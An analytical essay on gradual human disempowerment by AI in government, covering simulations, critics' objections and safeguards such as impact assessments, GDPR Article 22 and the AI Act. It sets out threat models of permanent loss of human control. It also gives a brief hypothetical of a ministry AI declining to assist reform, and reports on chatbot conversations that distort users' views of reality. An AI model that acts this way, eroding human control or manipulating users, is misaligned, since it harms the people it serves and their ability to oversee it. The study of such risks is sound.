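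In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if governments add formal ways to contest decisions and reserve attention for important problems. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose and are not forecasts. Nobody can check them against a real government, because the kind in the model doesn't exist yet.

The capacity cascade is the most believable part because something like it already happens. The US Department of Transportation turned to AI for drafting after losing many lawyers. But Sahoo's argument also depends on delegation causing further losses, and the department's experience doesn't show that yet.

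### Would people with loyal AI advisers notice?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known objection in a comment on the *Gradual Disempowerment* post on the forum LessWrong. He doubts that this kind of failure is plausible if engineers can cheaply solve alignment, which means making each AI system do what the people it works for intend. Anyone could then ask a trustworthy AI adviser what a proposed arrangement would lead to, and would choose something else if told they would lose control.

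On this view selfishness is enough, without wisdom or public spirit, because shareholders want to keep their money and politicians want to keep their jobs. Greenblatt also doesn't mind if AI runs every company, as long as people decide how to spend the profits.

Tom Davidson reaches a similar conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if nobody earns a wage, people will still own the companies, and governments can tax any AI system that earns its own money. Since most people own little, he expects wealth and power to concentrate among a few people. He guesses that everyone losing control even though alignment has been solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that aligned AI might govern better than people, who are often selfish and incompetent, and that a gradual loss of control would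 leave time to respond.

The authors have replied to both critics, mostly in online discussions. They think the objection overstates how much individuals control institutions even now. A prime minister serves the state's needs as much as she directs it, and a ministry's AI system would be loyal to the ministry. It might truthfully tell her that people were losing control, but decline to help with the drastic reform required because that would break the rules.

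"Gradual Disempowerment" also questions whether ownership guarantees power. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and someone who lives entirely on investments has no wages to fall back on if the state stops. David Duvenaud, a co-author, draws the same lesson from the monarchy in an interview with Robert Wiblin. But English kings noticed that they were losing power, and two of them fought to keep it. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne. The monarchy shows that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but not that they lose the power without noticing.

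The paper's most important reply concerns competition. In its example, two teams of people and AI are rivals. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The paper predicts that Team A will win and that Team A's people will no longer be in charge.

Greenblatt answers that Team B's condition puts it at almost no disadvantage if its AI is loyal, since the AI can compete just as hard and let the people decide later how to use what it gains. The disadvantage is larger if Team B first has to make its AI loyal. Suppose Team B is equally likely to start at any point from three months behind to three months ahead, and spends one month trying to make its AI loyal, with an even chance of success. It then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 1/3. Its people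 therefore have a 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 chance of winning and staying in charge, compared with 1/2 if no delay had been necessary.

That is a big loss, but Greenblatt expects it to happen only once. The paper predicts that it would recur, because each new generation of AI would offer another chance to gain an advantage by checking less. A team that faced odds like these every year would soon lose. Much of the disagreement is about whether the loss would recur, and nobody has evidence from sufficiently powerful AI systems to settle that.

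Loyal AI advisers may not solve problems that require cooperation. Countries in an arms race could each have a brilliant and honest AI diplomat and still fail to agree to stop. One author is unsure about this, and says the answer depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

If alignment is solved, Greenblatt and Davidson are probably right that some people would keep control. But a benefits claimant still couldn't demand an explanation from a dozen owners who don't need her taxes, any more than she could from a machine. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) proposes requiring AI developers to give outside firms enough access to adapt models to their users' interests, which would be unnecessary if everyone were going to get a loyal adviser anyway.

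### Would people resist?

Another objection is that the argument leaves out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička points out that in these scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, find allies and fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly over AI.

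Jedlička adds that AI now threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising. The scenarios also assume that AI spreads similarly everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. They may take different paths, and some may reverse course. Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

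He is right that a theory of society without conflict is incomplete, but not all of his examples support his case. The Luddites lost, and he himself calls the direct effect of such revolts short-lived. The writers won limits on the use of AI, but their strike worked because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. They do discuss revolt briefly, and argue that AI surveillance and automated police could stop a protest before it became a threat. If so, resistance is most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist.

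Governments have also taken back decisions they had delegated. When the pandemic cancelled England's school-leaving exams in 2020, the exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had recommended. Students protested, and the government dropped the algorithm's results four days after publishing them. In England and Wales, ministers handed much of the probation service to private companies in 2014 and took it back in 2021.

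Both reversals were possible because an alternative still existed. Teachers had already submitted their own grades, and the companies' probation officers could move back to the public service. These cases are good evidence that delegation can be reversed, but weaker evidence that it could be reversed after an office has used AI for twenty years and nobody remembers how to do the job.

### When would the loss be permanent?

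Critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because they don't separate dependence on AI from permanent loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have also lost, for good, every realistic means of getting it back. Neither heavy dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets this definition. People can have influence without supervising every action, as long as they can change a system's goals and challenge its decisions.

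Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish how much influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will keep or regain it. In an office whose software decides every case, people's current influence might be close to 0. The probability of regaining it could still be high if former staff could return within a month and a minister could cancel the contract.

For governments to lose control permanently, at least four things would have to be true:

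- Too few people could do the work, or learn it, before the lack of a working system caused a disaster.
- Votes, strikes, lawsuits and refusals to obey would no longer affect whoever, or whatever, made the decisions.
- No country or large institution would have kept a different arrangement that others could copy.
- No later crisis, technical breakdown or change of leadership would reopen the question.

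Sahoo's capacity cascade supports the first of these, and Kulveit's account of the state supports the second. The third is harder to believe, given the differences between countries that Jedlička describes. Kulveit's answer is that a country that held back might become too poor or weak to resist its rivals. That could happen, but only if removing people gave those rivals a large and lasting advantage.

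An office could test how far it has gone towards the first condition by turning its software off for a week and counting how many cases its staff decide correctly. A good result would rule out a permanent loss, but a poor one could still reflect a loss that can be reversed.

### What researchers have measured

Kulveit and his co-authors propose tracking human influence directly. In the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. In culture, researchers could measure how much of the widely consumed material people created. In the state, they could track how complex laws have become and how much AI takes part in writing and applying them.

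Some of these measures, such as wages, would give little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do everything. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) notes the more basic problem that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition. The paper suggests that methods like those used to forecast economic trends might detect disempowerment once researchers have formally defined it.

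The largest measurement so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a person's view of reality, replace her own value judgements or lead her to act against her values. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Two of the researchers, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also worked on the original disempowerment paper.

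The most common severe risk, distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks higher than usual, which is worrying if companies train models on such ratings. Moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes from conversations users chose to give feedback on, and the kind of people who do so may have changed. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm in single conversations, so their results are little evidence of whether a parliament or a benefits office is losing control.

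The evidence for the whole argument is therefore uneven, and it gets thinner towards the end:

| Step in the argument | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Fairly good. Strikes and tax revolts work, but researchers dispute the effect of oil |
| AI removes the need | Partial. AI does some official work, but no government can yet run without people |
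| Competition punishes those who hold back | Partial. Companies and states do race to adopt AI, but nobody has shown that keeping people in charge is ruinous |
| Losses in different areas reinforce one another | Historical examples, such as tobacco lobbying, but no measurement of the full loop with AI |
| The loss becomes permanent | None. This is conjecture, supported by reasoning and simulations |

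## Which institutional safeguards exist, and which are proposed?

The safeguards that would keep delegation to AI reversible also protect people from ordinary mistakes, so governments can adopt them without first settling how likely a permanent loss of control is. Most governments have promised such safeguards, but fewer have put them into practice. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that 126 had made some commitment to responsible AI. It found evidence that active policies were being carried out in only 55% of cases.

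### Assessing a system before anyone uses it

An impact assessment requires an agency to write down what could go wrong while it can still change or abandon its plan. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required one from federal departments since 2020. Officials answer a long questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects, and their answers produce a score that places it at one of four levels. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but, as Green notes, people must take part in the process and make the final decision at the two higher ones.

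Departments score themselves, and those that report at least 80% of the precautions on the list get 15% off their risk score. The third level begins just above 50%, so the reduction would move a system that scored 58% down to the second level, where no person has to make the decision. Consulting experts and testing data are worthwhile precautions, but they don't make the decision matter less to the person it affects.

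Canadian departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can dispute them. Departments had published only a few dozen by November 2025, when the government opened a register of more than 400 federal AI systems. Many of those systems make no decisions about people and need no assessment, so the difference doesn't prove that departments are evading the rule.

The European Union's AI Act will require public bodies, and some private firms such as banks that score credit, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Software that evaluates people's eligibility for public benefits counts as high-risk. An agency using such software must describe whom it could harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain, and send the results to a regulator. This duty doesn't apply yet, so its effectiveness is unknown.

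The main objection to both schemes is that the agency assessing a system usually wants to go ahead with it. The departments behind Robodebt signed a checklist stating that the program needed no legislation, and the program went ahead.

### Registers and contracts

A public register lists the systems an agency uses, so that journalists, researchers and lawyers know what to ask about. Fewer than one in five of the countries that Adams and colleagues studied require their governments to disclose such systems. Britain has required central departments to publish records of them since 2024, but there were only 33 records in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

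Australia will require a different form of disclosure from 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must include details of automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), guidance from the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, explains that the rule covers programs that make or inform decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or interests, so it includes systems that only advise. But a privacy policy describes an organisation's general practice, so someone whose claim fails would have to find the policy, read it and guess whether it applied to their case.

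An agency can protect itself better if its contract with a vendor requires access to logs, notice before the vendor changes the model, and permission for outsiders to test it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agency which cannot specify such terms, or judge a supplier's claims against them, has lost the ability to govern the system even before it starts running. The paper compares this to the Basel II banking rules, under which large banks disclosed their internal risk models to regulators who mostly lacked the expertise to check them. The 2008 financial crisis exposed that weakness.

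Good terms also require bargaining power. A small town buying from a large technology company may have to accept the standard contract. Similarly, Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds work on AI, writes in a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues that poorer countries have to regulate technologies they depend on and can't yet replace.

### Green's proposal: evidence first, then public approval

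Green wants agencies to justify a system in two stages before they use it. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Under his proposal, some uses, including police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the software became. For everything else, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. By trustworthy he means that outsiders can examine its code and training data and that it has passed rigorous tests on the task, which should be stricter when the stakes are higher.

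| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Software decides most or all cases | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps |

If people and software are to work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first with members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the software, for example whether they override it more often for one racial group than another.

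In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. A city department must explain in a report what it wants to use and why. The city council then discusses the report at a public meeting and can refuse permission. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the public-comment procedure that American agencies already follow for new regulations.

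Green's proposal would assign responsibility better than most current policies do. If the reviewers later missed errors, the head of the agency would have to explain why she had claimed they could catch them. But none of the 41 policies Green surveyed required testing people and software together before launch, so the evidence for his proposal is indirect.

The tests could also take a long time. Dane County took more than six years to find that its bail score made little difference. Public approval is also a weak protection for people the public dislikes. Dutch politicians were demanding tougher action on benefit fraud while the tax authority was ruining innocent parents, and they might well have approved its risk model. A vote would at least have left a record of who supported the model and on what evidence.

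### When does a score count as a decision?

The best-known European safeguard for systems already in use is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). According to the law firm TLT, such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law allows them. The last exception matters most for public agencies, because a government can pass the law that lets its own agencies automate.

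Companies can also try to avoid Article 22 by having a person adopt the machine's answer. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It noted that a poor score led this bank to refuse "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

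A benefits office that calls its risk score "advice" may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if staff nearly always follow the score. But how often staff agree with a score is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. Judges in Dane County made the recommended decision 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation. To measure reliance, a court would need to know what officials decide without a score, and few agencies record that.

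Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been free to automate most significant decisions, provided they tell people, let them contest the result and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain where a decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The Act counts a decision as automated if no person had "meaningful involvement" in it, so having a clerk approve everything unread shouldn't exempt an organisation from the safeguards. The new rules save officials from reviewing decisions that nobody disputes, but they depend on the affected person noticing a mistake and having the energy to complain.

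### The AI Act's rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that the people who check their output can understand the systems' limits, override or stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. Agencies must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act is more specific than most of the policies Green criticised, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. Overseers who know about automation bias may still miss errors if they have only 84 seconds for each case.

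The oversight rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that received final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the ComplexDiscovery newsletter. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, migration and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by certain EU safety laws. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including the oversight duty and the rights assessment.

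Systems already on the market on the starting date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. An agency that installs a benefits system in November 2027 may therefore have more than two and a half years before the rules apply to it.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service has since updated. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU "only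 bought (itself) more time". Someone who thinks the Act requires too little could make the same complaint. The delay also matters outside Europe's agencies, because other governments have passed little binding law. The AI Act accounts for about two thirds of the enforceable protections that countries in the Adams index had gained since the index's first edition.

### Can a computer make a decision at all?

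All these rules apply only if a decision has been made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter saying he could settle his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest and said the letter had been a mistake. An official had entered details into a template without considering whether to waive the rest of the interest.

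Two of the three Federal Court judges ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion, and that nobody had gone through the mental process. The third, Duncan Kerr, dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change as automated systems take over more of the work. The majority's reasoning could leave people with nothing to appeal against when software refuses a claim that no official has considered.

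A legislature can prevent this by attributing the computer's decisions to an official, as Australian social security law does. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written by the office that drafts Australia's federal laws, requires express legislative authority for any system that makes an administrative decision. Companion guidance from OPC (2025) warns that Senate committees will check whether a bill lets software make discretionary judgements, such as whether a person has made "reasonable efforts", or apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual consideration. Attributing a decision to an official gives the public somebody to question, but it doesn't help that official understand what the software did.

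Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Robodebt royal commission called for a consistent legal framework in 2023, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies. The government had not yet decided whether the rules would cover contractors, who would enforce them or what explanations people would receive, according to the technology site iXBT.

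Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September. She said of the framework, "More than two years on, it still doesn't exist" (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). According to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, the bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and would generally bar them from automating discretionary judgements (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). Bills from independents seldom pass without the government's support.

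### Reasons and appeals

People need to know why a decision was made before they can challenge it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator had turned down after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. The court did not think a complicated formula would do this, and suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator to assess, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes.

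An agency can meet this standard even with a model that nobody fully understands. The agency can change one fact, run the case again and see whether the answer changes. This test is more reliable than asking a language model to describe its own reasoning.

Appeals do more than explanations because a tribunal can reverse the decision, but as Robodebt showed, they help only the people who bring them. A legislature could allow tribunals to order an agency to find and reopen every case affected by the same fault. Such cases are much easier to find in a program's records than in officials' memories. Class actions sometimes achieve a similar result, but Robodebt's victims were still waiting for money in 2026.

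### One body has the duty and another has the evidence

An appeal tribunal will usually question the agency, because the agency must legally explain its decision, but it may not have the information to do so. Jankov and Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* points out that an AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, databases, software services and human steps controlled by different organisations. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the threshold that turned its score into a refusal. If the vendor then updates the model, it can become impossible to tell which version produced the disputed result.

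The Post Office and Fujitsu had the same problem with much simpler software. A newer version can arise between levels of government. Engin and colleagues observe that Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the British Parliament controls the data protection and medical device rules that govern AI in those services. A Scottish minister may therefore have to answer for a hospital's software without being able to change the rules it must meet.

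Laws can narrow the gap by requiring agencies to keep better records. The AI Act will require them to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is too short for many disputes about benefits. Under Robodebt, people received notices asking about income from up to five years earlier, and a claimant might not appeal until a charity tells her that she can.

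Another remedy is to move the duty to explain a decision to whoever has the evidence. The SCHUFA ruling does this to some extent. If the court had found that only the bank made a decision, the customer could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an independent registry that would tie every AI agent to a legally responsible person, who could withdraw the agent's authority at any time. They are promoting their own architecture, and they list testing it in practice as an open question. A registry would identify whom to sue, which would be useful when agents from several companies act together, but it would not by itself show why an agent closed somebody's file.

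### Who pays when a system is wrong?

Courts have so far been reluctant to let organisations blame their software. Blycha and colleagues cite two cases from 2024. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. An American judge allowed job applicants to pursue a claim that Workday, whose software screens candidates, had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The judge didn't decide whether Workday had done anything wrong, but the ruling means that a vendor may have to defend its product in court alongside its customers.

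Vendors can still use contracts to shift liability. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a September 2026 report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less money than the developers and are less able to spot a fault. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

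It also found the existing law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody coordinating them. Its examples included software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. It called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. A regulator could demand a vendor's records without waiting for a victim to sue. Only 28 of the countries in the Adams index had an independent body to oversee AI.

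From 9 December 2026, revised EU rules on defective products cover software. They let a court order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. This is one of the most direct remedies for the evidence gap, but it applies only to injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a woman whose only loss is three months of benefit payments.

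Compensation does less to change a public agency's behaviour than a company's, because taxpayers bear the cost. It is still worth paying because victims need it. To influence the agency's next decision, a government would have to take the money from the budget of the department that saved money through the error, or make the officials who approved the system explain the error in public.

### Decisions that only people should make

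Some writers want to reserve certain decisions for people, however good the software becomes. Engin and colleagues call these the "non-delegable core" of government. This core includes decisions that determine fundamental rights, use the state's coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance.

Engin and colleagues base their argument on accountability, so it would still apply if machines made better decisions than people. Whoever exercises the state's power must be someone the public can punish, remove or overrule. That person's authority must come from the public through an unbroken chain, such as from voters to parliament to a minister to an official. People authorise other people, so a chain that ends in a machine has not given the authority to anyone. Somebody must also answer for consequences that appear years later.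 Engin and colleagues conclude that a person must take part in making these decisions, not merely review them afterwards.

They answer three objections:

- **People wrote the system's rules, so the decisions are already human.** They reply that these are decisions for which nobody can write adequate rules beforehand.
- **A second AI system could check the first.** This makes the chain longer, but it still doesn't end in a person.
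- **Software can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge.** They accept this, but reply that it improves the decision without providing anyone to answer for it.

The argument is convincing when an official has to decide whether a claimant who left her job to care for a sick parent had "good cause". It is much less convincing when the claim depends only on whether her earnings were below a limit. Engin and colleagues say that no agency should delegate welfare determinations, but their first reply doesn't cover those that involve only arithmetic. A minister already answers to parliament for refusals by clerks she has never met. She could answer in the same way for a program she had approved, as long as she could find out what it did.

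Germany's restriction on automation is easier to defend. Since 2017 its administrative procedure law has let an authority fully automate a decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement. Chaney's bill would set a similar limit in Australia. But governments can make a decision eligible for automation by removing the discretion from it. A ministry that wants to automate claims about "good cause" could redefine the phrase as a doctor-certified illness. The claimant with the sick parent would then lose under that rule, without any official having broken the ban on automating discretion.

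Engin and colleagues also apply their idea to patterns of decisions. When a social media platform removes one post, it may hardly matter, but millions of removals can change what a country gets to read. No person could take part in every decision, so they call for an institution that watches the overall pattern and has the power to correct it.

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). He wants a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. *Business Quarter* (December 2026) reports that he thinks international principles should come before a British AI bill, so the Joint Committee may have to wait for the government to act on its main recommendation. A call for human control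 also doesn't settle where a person has to be involved, which Engin and colleagues try to work out.

### Expiry dates and staff who can take over

Engin and colleagues worry that today's AI systems could take choices away from future citizens by becoming too deeply embedded to remove. One response is to have the law that permits a system expire after, say, four years unless parliament renews it. Before renewal, the agency would have to show how well the system had worked. The system would therefore stop if nobody acted, whereas existing arrangements usually continue by default.

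Governments have long used expiry dates in other fields, with mixed results. The US Congress attached them to parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 2001, and then renewed those parts repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. If a benefits agency had no other way of paying people, renewal of its system would be almost automatic, so an expiry date works only if someone could take over the system's job.

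Since January 2025 the EU has required banks to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions, so that they can move the work to another supplier or back to their own staff. A public agency that uses AI to decide cases could have a similar plan and test it by having some staff decide cases without AI.

Suppose an office handles 100,000 claims a year, and each takes an hour without software or ten minutes with it. If each employee works 1,650 hours a year, the office needs about 61 people without software and ten with it. If staff decide 5% of the claims without software to maintain their skills, the office needs about 13 people. It pays three extra salaries but still saves most of the money. If the software failed, those 13 people could decide only about a fifth of the claims. They could handle the most urgent ones and train others, but the rest of the claimants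 would have to wait.

### What the safeguards cost

Delay can also harm people. If a new system would cut wrongful refusals from 8% to 5% of those 100,000 claims, each year spent on assessments and hearings leaves another 3,000 people without money they are owed. Human reviewers can also make a good system worse by overturning too many correct decisions.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court set out a test for weighing a safeguard's benefits against its costs. Courts consider what the person stands to lose, how likely an error is, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. On this test, an agency should put far more effort into checking refusals and debts than approvals, as Medicare's trial does. The test easily justifies keeping complete logs, because storage is cheap and logging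 doesn't delay decisions. It may not justify requiring a signature on every letter, which takes a great deal of staff time and may catch very few errors.

The test also suggests a schedule for Green's approach. An agency could run the new system alongside its officials for a few months without using its answers. This would delay any benefits, but the system's mistakes would affect nobody during that time. The agency could then begin using the system for approvals, where mistakes do less harm.

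### The refused claim again

Suppose the woman whose employer reported her wages late claims benefit in 2031, from an agency in an EU country that follows every rule described here. The agency assessed the system's effect on people's rights before using it, but the assessment covers late wage reports only if somebody thought of them. Tests on old cases may also miss the problem, because if officials used to trust the wage records too, they refused people like her, and the tests count those refusals as correct.

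Suppose an automated system refuses a woman's benefit claim, and a trained reviewer upholds the refusal after seeing earnings recorded for the disputed month. The agency writes to her that it would have paid if the record had shown no earnings, so she knows which fact to dispute. She sends in her payslips, an official with the power to change the decision reads them, and she gets her arrears. This is a far better outcome than Robodebt's victims had.

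She has still gone weeks without money. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required agencies to hold a hearing before cutting off a person's welfare payments, so that an error doesn't leave people penniless while they contest it. A similar rule in her country wouldn't protect her, because she is a new claimant with no payments to continue. The agency could pay her provisionally and recover the money if her claim failed, but it would lose some money to people who weren't entitled to it and couldn't repay it.

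Other people whose employers reported late may have received the same letter and assumed that the computer was right. The reviewer would have agreed with the record in their cases too, so the override figures would look normal. The agency could search its logs for every refusal that depended on a late report, but it would have to pay the people it found, and probably none of these rules clearly requires it to look.
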